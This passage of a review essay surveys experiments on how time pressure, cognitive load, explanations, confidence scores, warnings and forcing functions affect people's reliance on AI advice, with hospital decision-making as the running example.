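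Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey for the opposite result, that people relied less on an aid when time was short. Rieger and Manzey's participants searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each, with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, people saw the aid's result before they inspected the luggage, and having less time made their decisions worse with or without the aid. In the other, they saw the result afterwards, and having less time worsened decisions only for people without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

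The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who planned missile strikes with automated help. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Whether a researcher reported more reliance or no change would therefore depend on whether they counted uses or compared strategies. But the choice of measure cannot fully explain why Rice and Keller's participants did better under pressure and Rieger and Manzey's did not.

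The aid's accuracy does not explain it either. Rice's drone experiment showed that accuracy determines whether extra reliance helps, but Rieger and Manzey also tested a highly reliable aid and found no benefit from time pressure.

A more promising explanation is that the deadlines shortened different parts of the decision. Cao and colleagues tested this in 2023 with people who gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time to look at the case before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise usually reduced it. Anchoring would predict this, since people who have just committed to an answer need time to move away from it. The effects also varied with the task.

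Rosbach's result also fits this account. The pathologists had given their own answers two weeks earlier, so the AI's figure was the more recent one when the countdown started. Rieger and Manzey's first experiment fits less well, because people in a hurry did worse. The advice came first there too, so if they were anchoring on it, they should have stayed close to the highly reliable aid and done better, as participants did in Rice and Keller's study.

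The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether accepting the AI's advice saves time. A deadline gives people a reason to accept the advice if they can then move on to the next case. They gain less by agreeing when they have a fixed few seconds with each image whatever they decide. None of these studies compared the two arrangements.

### Medicines for imaginary aliens

In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, agreeing with the AI saved time. Participants played doctors with a queue of sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. For each alien, they chose one of several medicines. The best choice earned a full point, and one that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half.

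An AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules. One group saw this advice at once, while a second had to give their own answer first. A third got a random mix of immediate advice, advice after answering and no advice, and a fourth worked without AI.

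The researchers first alternated shifts with on-screen timers and shifts without. Among people who saw the advice immediately, the share of flawed recommendations they followed rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If this also happens in hospitals, a doctor who learns to skim explanations during a busy week may keep skimming them when there is more time.

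In the second experiment, 316 people therefore each worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One timer counted down the whole session and another recommended 60 seconds per alien, though nobody had to stop when it ran out. In each pair of figures in this table, the first is without timers and the second is with them.

| Type of help | Seconds per alien | Accuracy | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
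| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
| Advice at once | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI help performed about equally well and took about the same time. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately became much faster than the other two groups and followed significantly more flawed advice. Their accuracy was not measurably lower, though, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point.

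The best type of help depends on how many patients are waiting. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice at once can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, worth about 22 points, while someone who answers before seeing it can treat about 22, worth about 17 points. If untreated patients suffer, showing the advice at once is better, even though it lets through more of the AI's mistakes. If only 22 patients are waiting, the case for it is weaker, because the time saved doesn't allow any more patients to be treated.

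The best time to show the advice also varied from person to person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a half who often followed flawed advice and a half who seldom did. On hard cases under time pressure, those who often followed it scored 55% when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half were about as accurate either way, and usually faster when they saw the advice at once. So making people answer first seems to help mainly those who would otherwise copy the AI.

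This was an exploratory analysis of the people who received the mixture, so each comparison uses a small part of the sample. But people's tendency to follow flawed advice was fairly stable between the two halves of the session, whereas short personality questionnaires did not significantly predict it. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that software could track how someone uses advice and adjust the help accordingly. This would be harder in a hospital, because the software would have to identify which of its recommendations had been flawed.

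The screen showed all the aliens' symptoms and rules, so participants could check any recommendation by working through the rules, without outside knowledge. A doctor usually can't check a score so completely, and a mistake has worse consequences for her patient than a lost point.

### Ten minutes or thirty with a chatbot

People can use language models throughout a long task, not just for a single answer, which raises a further question about time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the water and was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and had to write an essay defending their decision on the offer.

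Participants had either 10 minutes, which had felt rushed in pilot tests, or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o with access to all the documents. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
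|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Zhi and colleagues conclude that having a chatbot from the start helps people who are short of time and harms people who are not. The statistical evidence that the chatbot's effect depended on how long people had is strong, but comparisons between individual groups support the conclusion less well. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better than those who never had it. The late group had just over three minutes with the chatbot, and many said they could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores was significant.

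The evidence is clearer that people who began with the chatbot gained less from extra time. Those who started alone scored three to four points higher with 30 minutes than with 10. Those who had the chatbot throughout gained only 1.2 points, and those who had it only at the start made no significant gain. Nearly all the extra arguments in these two groups' essays were ones the chatbot had also given them. With 30 minutes, people who had it throughout also remembered the main ideas of fewer documents (2.0) than people who never had it (3.0).

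People who got the chatbot late in the 30 minutes made as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Some had written only arguments against the company's offer, then asked the chatbot and added a few in favour. They had formed their own view by then and used the chatbot to test it.

The researchers found no case in their own testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment does not show whether hurried people would have caught its errors. The experiment mainly concerns how much thinking people do for themselves, which Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly in *Offloading Score*. They hired 40 freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours.

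Software recorded what the programmers did and divided it into steps. For each step done with AI, a language model estimated the steps that an average person would have needed without it. The offloading score is then

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps actually taken) ÷ steps without AI

The score is the share of steps the AI tool saved, so a programmer who took 60 steps and would have needed 100 without it scores 0.4. The average was 0.45 for programmers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in about 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often.

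Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that deadlines increase reliance, and tested the score by checking whether it was higher under time pressure. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers would have doubted the score rather than the assumption, so the difference is weaker evidence that deadlines increase reliance than it looks. Other measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, differed less clearly between the groups. Still, the shift towards direct reuse suggests that people in a hurry save time partly by checking less.

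One study they cite in support of their assumption is Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Performance pressure is broader than a deadline, because it includes anything that makes the consequences of doing badly more serious. Haduong and Smith asked people to identify spam reviews with advice from an AI, and varied the money at stake and the time allowed. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of the advice, and others made it worse.

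The two kinds of pressure can have opposite effects. A doctor who fears a coroner's questions may read an explanation twice, while one with a minute left may not open it. The doctor on the night shift is under both kinds of pressure, so an experiment that uses only a countdown may not show what she would do.

### Which explanations to read

These studies timed whole decisions or whole tasks, so they don't show how much time the explanations themselves take. Suppose a doctor has an hour to review 30 cases. She needs 90 seconds to judge each one, or 45 minutes in total. Reading a explanation takes another 45 seconds per case, which would bring the total to 67.5 minutes. To read them all and finish on time, she would have to cut her own judgement to 75 seconds per case, which would make her less able to form the opinion she needs to check the explanations against.

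She could instead read an explanation only when she disagrees with the model, as one of the South Carolina clinicians preferred. If they disagree in 20% of cases, she reads six explanations and finishes in 49.5 minutes. This works only if she judges each case before she sees the model's answer, since otherwise she may not notice that she would have disagreed.

It also misses the cases where she and the model make the same mistake. Suppose this happens in two of the 24 cases where they agree. She cannot tell those two from the other 22. In her remaining 10.5 minutes she could read 14 more explanations, and if she picked them at random from the 24, she would open just over one of the two on average. To catch the mistake, she would then have to find fault with the reasons for an answer she already believes.

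Alternatively, she could spend the 10.5 minutes on the six patients she and the model disagree about, which would give her another 105 seconds for each. If the disagreement is over a yes-or-no question, either she or the model is wrong, and she could use the extra time to work out which.

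## How much mental effort do explanations demand, and do people spend it?

A doctor with time to spare may still not read the reasons for a model's score, because reading them takes effort. To compare a list of feature weights with her own judgement, she has to keep the weights in mind while she recalls how the patient looked and which of his results are recent. She does this in working memory, which holds and manipulates information for a short time. By a common estimate, an adult can keep only about four unrelated items in it at once.

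Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on this limited capacity and on attention. The educational psychologist John Sweller, who began developing cognitive load theory in the 1980s, distinguished intrinsic load, which comes from the task itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. Judging whether a patient will deteriorate is demanding in itself because the doctor has to consider how the patient's lactate, breathing and heart rate relate to one another. If the software shows the score on one screen and the vital signs on another, she also has to remember numbers as she switches between them. Showing them together would reduce the extraneous load, but she would still have to make the same judgement.

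An explanation can affect both kinds of load. It may make her task easier by pointing to the result that matters most, but it also gives her more to read.

Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, found no detectable link between people's working memory and how important they thought it was to understand an AI's decisions, in any of three uses of AI. The study tested the idea that people with more working memory might want explanations more because they can think about them more easily. The 215 participants had to remember where between three and six numbers had appeared on a grid. They also read about an AI that detects skin cancer, one that sets the price of car insurance and one that chooses social-media posts, and rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand each AI's decisions. The ratings averaged 7.3 for skin cancer, 7.6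 for insurance and 6.2 for social media.

Liebherr and colleagues suggest that their participants generally had enough working memory to follow an explanation. But nobody in the study used an AI or saw an explanation, and wanting an explanation doesn't mean someone can use it. People with less working memory may still get less out of explanations.

### Measuring load

The best-known measure of load is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. It is cheap and easy to use, but people have to remember how hard they worked, and two people who worked equally hard may give different ratings. A low score may mean that an explanation was easy to follow or that the participant ignored it.

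Software can record response times without interrupting anyone, but they are an ambiguous measure of mental effort. People may respond slowly because of careful thought, confusion, slow reading or a phone call, and a quick response may come from an expert who saw the answer at once or from someone who clicked without looking.

Researchers can also give people a second task while they read an explanation, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they react more slowly or miss tones, the explanation has probably left them little attention to spare. This measures load as it happens, but the tones add to the load, and some people will concentrate on them and neglect the explanation. Listening for a tone may also interfere less with reading a chart than a visual task would.

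Some researchers estimate mental load from the explanation alone. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), they often count the features it mentions or measure how far its charts depart from straight lines. Such counts are convenient for designers, but a doctor may find seven familiar vital signs easier to take in than two unfamiliar statistics. Using fewer features also limits what an explanation can convey, and people lose trust in explanations that are too simple.

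### Which explanations demand least?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce mental effort. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer care, cites one group who argue that any explanation can reduce effort and another who found no significant difference in effort between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's output. The study recommends explanations that are concise, visually clear and limited to relevant information.

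Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, compared several types of explanation with 271 prospective doctors, using a COVID-19 case. The type of explanation strongly affected their cognitive load, performance and time taken. Local explanations, which concern a single output, ranked highest for mental efficiency. This is plausible, since someone deciding about one patient can use a local explanation without searching a description of the whole model for the relevant part.

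Herm (2023) also reports in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities*, that load was correlated with performance and time. These correlations do not show that load caused poor performance or slow work, because people who find a case difficult are likely to report more effort, take longer and make more mistakes whatever explanation they are given. Low load is not always desirable either, since the least demanding way to use an AI is to accept its advice without reading it.

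### An apartment with three bathrooms

Earlier experiments suggest that too much information can distract people from a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

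People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box, even though participants would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The number of features did not clearly affect how well people corrected it. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

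In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded participants with information, so they failed to notice the odd number of bathrooms. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as anyone else. In a fourth experiment, people who saw the formula again did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message in red warned them that the apartment was unusual.

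Overload is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers did not measure mental load. The formula may instead have made the high price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for more than $1 million of it. A warning to consider the unusual layout could have counteracted that effect too.

The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading the same formula. They saw how much it added for a bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit that weakness. So a visible formula can help someone looking for faults in a model but hinder someone pricing one apartment after another.

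### When a check is worth the effort

Overload prevents people from taking in everything on the screen, but even those who could check a model's advice may decide that it is not worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, usually without being aware of it. If so, overreliance is partly a choice, and designers can influence it by making checks easier or more rewarding.

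The gain from a check can be written as

expected benefit = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss if it does not

Suppose a doctor uses a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, a check catches half of its errors, and each uncaught error does 20 units of harm, measured on the same scale as effort. The expected benefit of a check is 0.10 × 0.50 × 20 = 1.0. The doctor will skip a check that takes 1.5 units of effort, but an explanation that halves the effort to 0.75 will lead her to check. An explanation that takes as much effort to follow as judging the patient afresh will not change her decision.

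| Situation | Benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Explanation makes checking easier | 1.0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| No explanation, but an error costs 40 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Explanation makes checking easier, but is so persuasive that she catches only a quarter of errors | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Explanation makes checking easier, but the model is wrong in only 5% of cases | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |

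The last row suggests that people will check less as models improve, although each remaining error does as much harm as before.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

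The mazes were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). The table shows how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers after each change.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a drawn path to easy or medium mazes | No detectable change |
| Added a drawn path to hard mazes | Fell |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, in medium or hard mazes | Higher than with the drawing, and no different from having no explanation |
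| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, in hard mazes | Fell to zero |
| Raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, in hard mazes | Fell |

The written directions described the same kind of path as the drawing but were much harder to follow, so this comparison is mostly about the mental load that comes from presentation. The zero for the blue path comes from only 15 people, who each saw just a few wrong answers, but it still suggests that people rarely accept advice once they can see it is wrong.

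In the last study, participants could get an explanation by accepting a smaller reward. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth only 5 or 10 cents, but their choices followed the pattern the researchers had predicted.

The results for medium mazes fit the account less well. The researchers had expected drawn paths to reduce overreliance there too, and when this did not happen they suggested that the mazes were not hard enough. They also suggest that in Bansal's experiment, judging a review may have been too easy for explanations to save any effort, while the explanations of the law-school questions may have been too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but almost any failure of an explanation can be blamed afterwards on an easy task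 or a difficult explanation. A stricter test would measure how much effort the task and the explanation each require before predicting where explanations will help.

A drawn path also gives users much better evidence than most explanations do. If it crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning is certainly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP, by contrast, do not necessarily enable users to judge whether a prediction is correct. The maze results therefore apply better to the Siemens factory, where a heat map could show a worker where a component was missing, than to a hospital ward.

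### Explanations that confirm a first choice

People seem to check an AI least when it agrees with them, which is also when they have least reason to. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI that was correct for 11 of the 15 students, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw how much each feature had mattered, shown as colours in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

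In the later part of the study, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. The explanation happened to be for the easiest case of the set, and the AI had agreed with all of these participants' first choices.

A few participants may have read the instruction but thought it was a mistake, because it told them to give a wrong answer. But response times also suggest that many did not read closely. In about 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They took roughly half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

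This difference was about the same with or without an explanation to read, so some of it reflects how quickly people can confirm an answer they have already given. The quick participants were not careless either. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases.

The study offers no evidence that reading for longer improves judgement. People spent about four times as long on their final choice with the text as with no explanation, and the text was also the most persuasive format. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds of their switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with the text as without an explanation. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right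 (77%).

People with AI experience did better with the text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and explored these patterns afterwards, so the results for small groups need confirmation.

### People who enjoy thinking

Some people check more than others because they enjoy it. Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their "need for cognition", and measure it by asking people, for example, how much they agree that they prefer complex problems to simple ones. In the cost-benefit account, someone with a high need for cognition finds checking less of a burden, or even pleasant, and so should check without much help from an explanation.

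Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations in hard mazes to matter less to people who enjoy thinking, but found no clear evidence of this. They suggest that the hard mazes may have been so demanding that even these people relied on the AI. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, they did find that explanations made less difference to people who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking. They describe their results as mixed.

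Need for cognition is also different from ability, since someone may enjoy difficult problems and be bad at them. The people in Liebherr's study who rated their own intellect more highly cared slightly more about having insurance prices explained (a correlation of 0.14), but not about having skin-cancer detection or social-media feeds explained. Swaroop's team also found that short personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would follow flawed advice. A hospital would therefore have little reason to use a questionnaire to decide which doctors need explanations.

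### Is it a mistake to skip an explanation?

Skipping an explanation can be a sensible use of attention. Suppose a doctor and a model agree on 80 patients out of 100 and disagree on 20, and the model is wrong about three of the 80 and seven of the 20. If checking the explanation catches half the errors and each uncaught error does 20 units of harm, checking prevents an average of 3.5 units per patient when they disagree but less than 0.4 when they agree. If the effort of a check counts as 0.75 units on the same scale, checking is worthwhile only for the 20, even though the three errors she shares with the model then go uncaught.

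This reasoning depends on her knowing how often the model is wrong. If she thinks it errs in 5% of cases when it actually errs in 10%, she will value an average check at 0.5 instead of 1.0 and skip one that is worth making. People tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models that explain their answers, so an explanation may discourage the check it was meant to support.

The doctor also does the checking, while her patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If she gives his loss only half its real weight, she will again value the check at 0.5 and skip it. That may be a sensible use of her attention from her own point of view and still fail her patient. In the maze study, the person who did the checking also received the bonus. In a hospital, the person who checks may not be the one who benefits, which is one reason some designers build systems that force people to think before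 they accept advice.

Even a conscientious doctor may do better to leave some checks to others. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Validation takes a lot of work, but every doctor who uses the tool can then rely on it, whereas doctors have to work through a new explanation for every patient.

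## What helps people rely on a model when they should?

If a busy doctor has good reasons to skip an explanation, a better explanation may not help her much. Researchers have tried other remedies, such as changing when people see the advice, telling them how sure the model is, or showing them how good their own judgement is. A hospital choosing among these needs to know whether each one makes staff accept less wrong advice, whether it makes them reject more right advice, how much time and effort it takes, and which staff it helps. Many studies measure only the first of these, but a remedy can make staff accept less wrong advice simply by making them suspicious of all advice.

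### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone reason first. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI. For example, a rule may require a doctor to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. An AI tool can hide its advice until the user has entered their own answer, waited for some time or asked for the advice.

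Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. Results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

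| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong they still picked the right ingredient far less often than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. The researchers do not report that comparison, and the gap may be due to chance, but if forcing led people to reject slightly more correct advice, that would explain why catching more errors did not improve accuracy overall.

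Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a hospital let its staff vote on a design, they might therefore choose one that leads them to miss more of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both halves improved at finding the carbohydrate source, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the evidence for unequal benefits is limited to the harder part of the task, choosing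 the best replacement.

Later studies of having people decide before they see the AI's answer have had mixed results. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes studies in which deciding first raised accuracy only because people followed the AI more often, including when the AI was wrong. In the experiment with sick aliens, it helped mainly those who would otherwise have copied the AI.

### Questions about an AI's plan

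Deciding first is impractical when an AI writes a whole report, because few people will write their own version to compare. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking questions about the AI's plan instead. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

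One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest mistakes, and people who imagined a failure overlooked the most. Only these two groups differed significantly from each other in overreliance. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the researchers' claim that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance is stronger than this comparison supports. Groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected a sound plan or in the overall effort they reported. People who answered both kinds of question rated the questions more helpful than the other groups did, but were not measurably better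 at catching mistakes.

The paper's appendix makes the result harder to trust. In an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions was 33% accurate and the control group 52%, the reverse of their ranking in the main results. People also did better on faulty plans than on sound ones, again the opposite of the main results. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in this analysis, which would explain both reversals. But they describe the two analyses as consistent, and until they clear this up, the study is weak evidence for any of the questions.

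Twelve interviews suggest how asking about assumptions might help. One person had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. When asked what a step assumed, they noticed that the AI seemed to be relying on information missing from the source document. A general instruction to think carefully would not have directed them to that problem.

### Showing how sure the model is

A model's outputs can also come with confidence scores. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Of 100 outputs given 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident.

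A model's confidence can be calibrated without helping people decide which cases to check. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and gives all 100 a confidence of 80%, its confidence is calibrated, but a doctor can't use it to tell which 20 to doubt. Suppose the model instead gives 60 cases a confidence of 90% and the other 40 a confidence of 65%, and both figures are accurate. It will be wrong in 6 of the 60 cases and 14 of the 40. If the doctor checks only the 40, she will look at 14 of the 20 errors, whereas 40 cases picked at random would contain about 8.

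If she is right 75% of the time by herself, she should follow the model in the 60 cases where it is 90% sure and her own judgement in the 40 where it is 65% sure. She will then be right in 54 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, or 84 in all, compared with 80 for the model alone and 75 for her alone. However, cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If her accuracy on those 40 is only 65%, she will do no better than the model alone.

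Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence figures are wrong by having 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. Calibrated confidence improved people's accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated confidence improved it by 2%, which could be chance. Miscalibration made people more likely to accept wrong answers that the AI marked as confident and to reject right answers that it marked as doubtful.

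Participants also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to display high confidence scores, whether or not they are accurate.

A percentage takes only a second to read, which may be an advantage over remedies that require more thought. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to make meal choices for diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six further aids. When the suggestion was wrong, they kept 109 of their 203 correct answers, an RSR of 0.54. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, a RAIR of 0.42.

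Accuracy rose significantly in the group that then saw confidence levels, but not in the groups that answered questions from the AI or gave it feedback. But each group had only 18 people, and the researchers compared people's answers with their own earlier ones instead of comparing the aids with each other. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same question a third time.

Chatbots are a harder case. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that language models cannot yet state their uncertainty reliably and tend to sound confident by default. Researchers are working on better estimates, but a chatbot that writes "I am 90% sure" may be right much less than 90% of the time. A hospital would have to compare these figures with outcomes before showing them to doctors.

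### Warning people

Most chatbots come with a short disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults saw either such a disclaimer or a fuller warning about language models. The fuller warnings described specific risks, gave examples of bad answers to health questions and explained why they were bad. Some versions also explained how language models produce such answers.

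The fuller warnings lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Warnings about health risks lowered it more than general ones, but explaining how the faults arise made no clear difference. People became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship, regardless of what they had read.

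The researchers had also hoped that warnings would make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence did not rise. Confidence was higher with the warnings only among people who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge. Many participants commented that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

More confidence would not necessarily have been better. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI were the most confident about when to rely on it, and some of them may have been too confident. A larger limitation is that participants read prepared conversations and never had to accept or reject an answer. With less trust, they might reject more wrong advice, or they might mainly reject more right advice, as the secondary-school students did after reading about ChatGPT's limits.

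### Knowing one's own limits

To choose between her own judgement and a model's, a doctor needs to know how often she is right as well as how often the model is. If she thinks she is right 90% of the time but is actually right only 70%, she will overrule a model that is right 80% of the time, even though she would do better to follow it.

Cau and Spano tried to correct this kind of error. In their first study, 128 people made 20 predictions about strangers' incomes, without AI, and said how confident they were. By the researchers' threshold, 90.6% were overconfident and one person was underconfident. In a second study, 159 people did the same and then learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After that, they made 20 more predictions, either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help.

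Learning this improved neither accuracy nor the calibration of confidence among people who continued alone. Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy, but confidence became better calibrated only among people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Cau and Spano conclude that these people were aligning too closely with the AI. Someone who copies a well-calibrated AI's answers and percentages will look well calibrated without learning anything about her own judgement.

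A doctor who learns that she is overconfident has a reason to doubt every diagnosis a little, but she can't tell which ones to doubt most. A general course on AI has the same limitation. It might help the doctor more to learn that she is right about 85% of chest infections but only 55% of strokes. The German estate agents got better at choosing which apartments to hand over to the AI, but they had seen charts of how it worked as well as feedback on their own confidence.

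### Practising on the model's mistakes

People might also learn a model's weaknesses by working with it and finding out after each case whether it was right. Bansal and other colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Participants judged whether objects from an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI that made its mistakes on objects with certain features. The AI's weaknesses were easier to learn, and participants did better, when those features formed a simple pattern and the AI failed on them consistently.

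Feedback does little when there is no pattern to learn, as in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, where the pool of AIs changed after every decision. In the meal study by Chen, Luo and Sra, a running display of the AI's and the user's performance had no clear effect on accuracy (p = 0.092).

In a hospital, a doctor may never learn how a patient did after he left her ward, and errors may be too rare for her to see a pattern. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, 20 ordinary patients will include about two errors. A trainer could instead choose 20 past patients, eight of whom had recently had a seizure, and let her discover that the model scored most of those eight too high. This practice would take her about an hour away from the ward and no time at the bedside. The trainer would also have to tell her how often the model is wrong overall, or she might think it errs far more often than it does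 and reject good advice. The assembly-line experiment makes the idea plausible, but its objects and AI were made up, so a hospital would need to test whether its own doctors catch more errors after the training.

### Evidence for and against several options

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, Jacovi's co-author, proposes a larger change. He argues that people should choose which possibilities to consider, and that software should show them the evidence for and against each instead of recommending one answer and then defending it. The doctor might ask whether infection, dehydration or a recent seizure caused her patient's high lactate, and see what in his record supports or counts against each.

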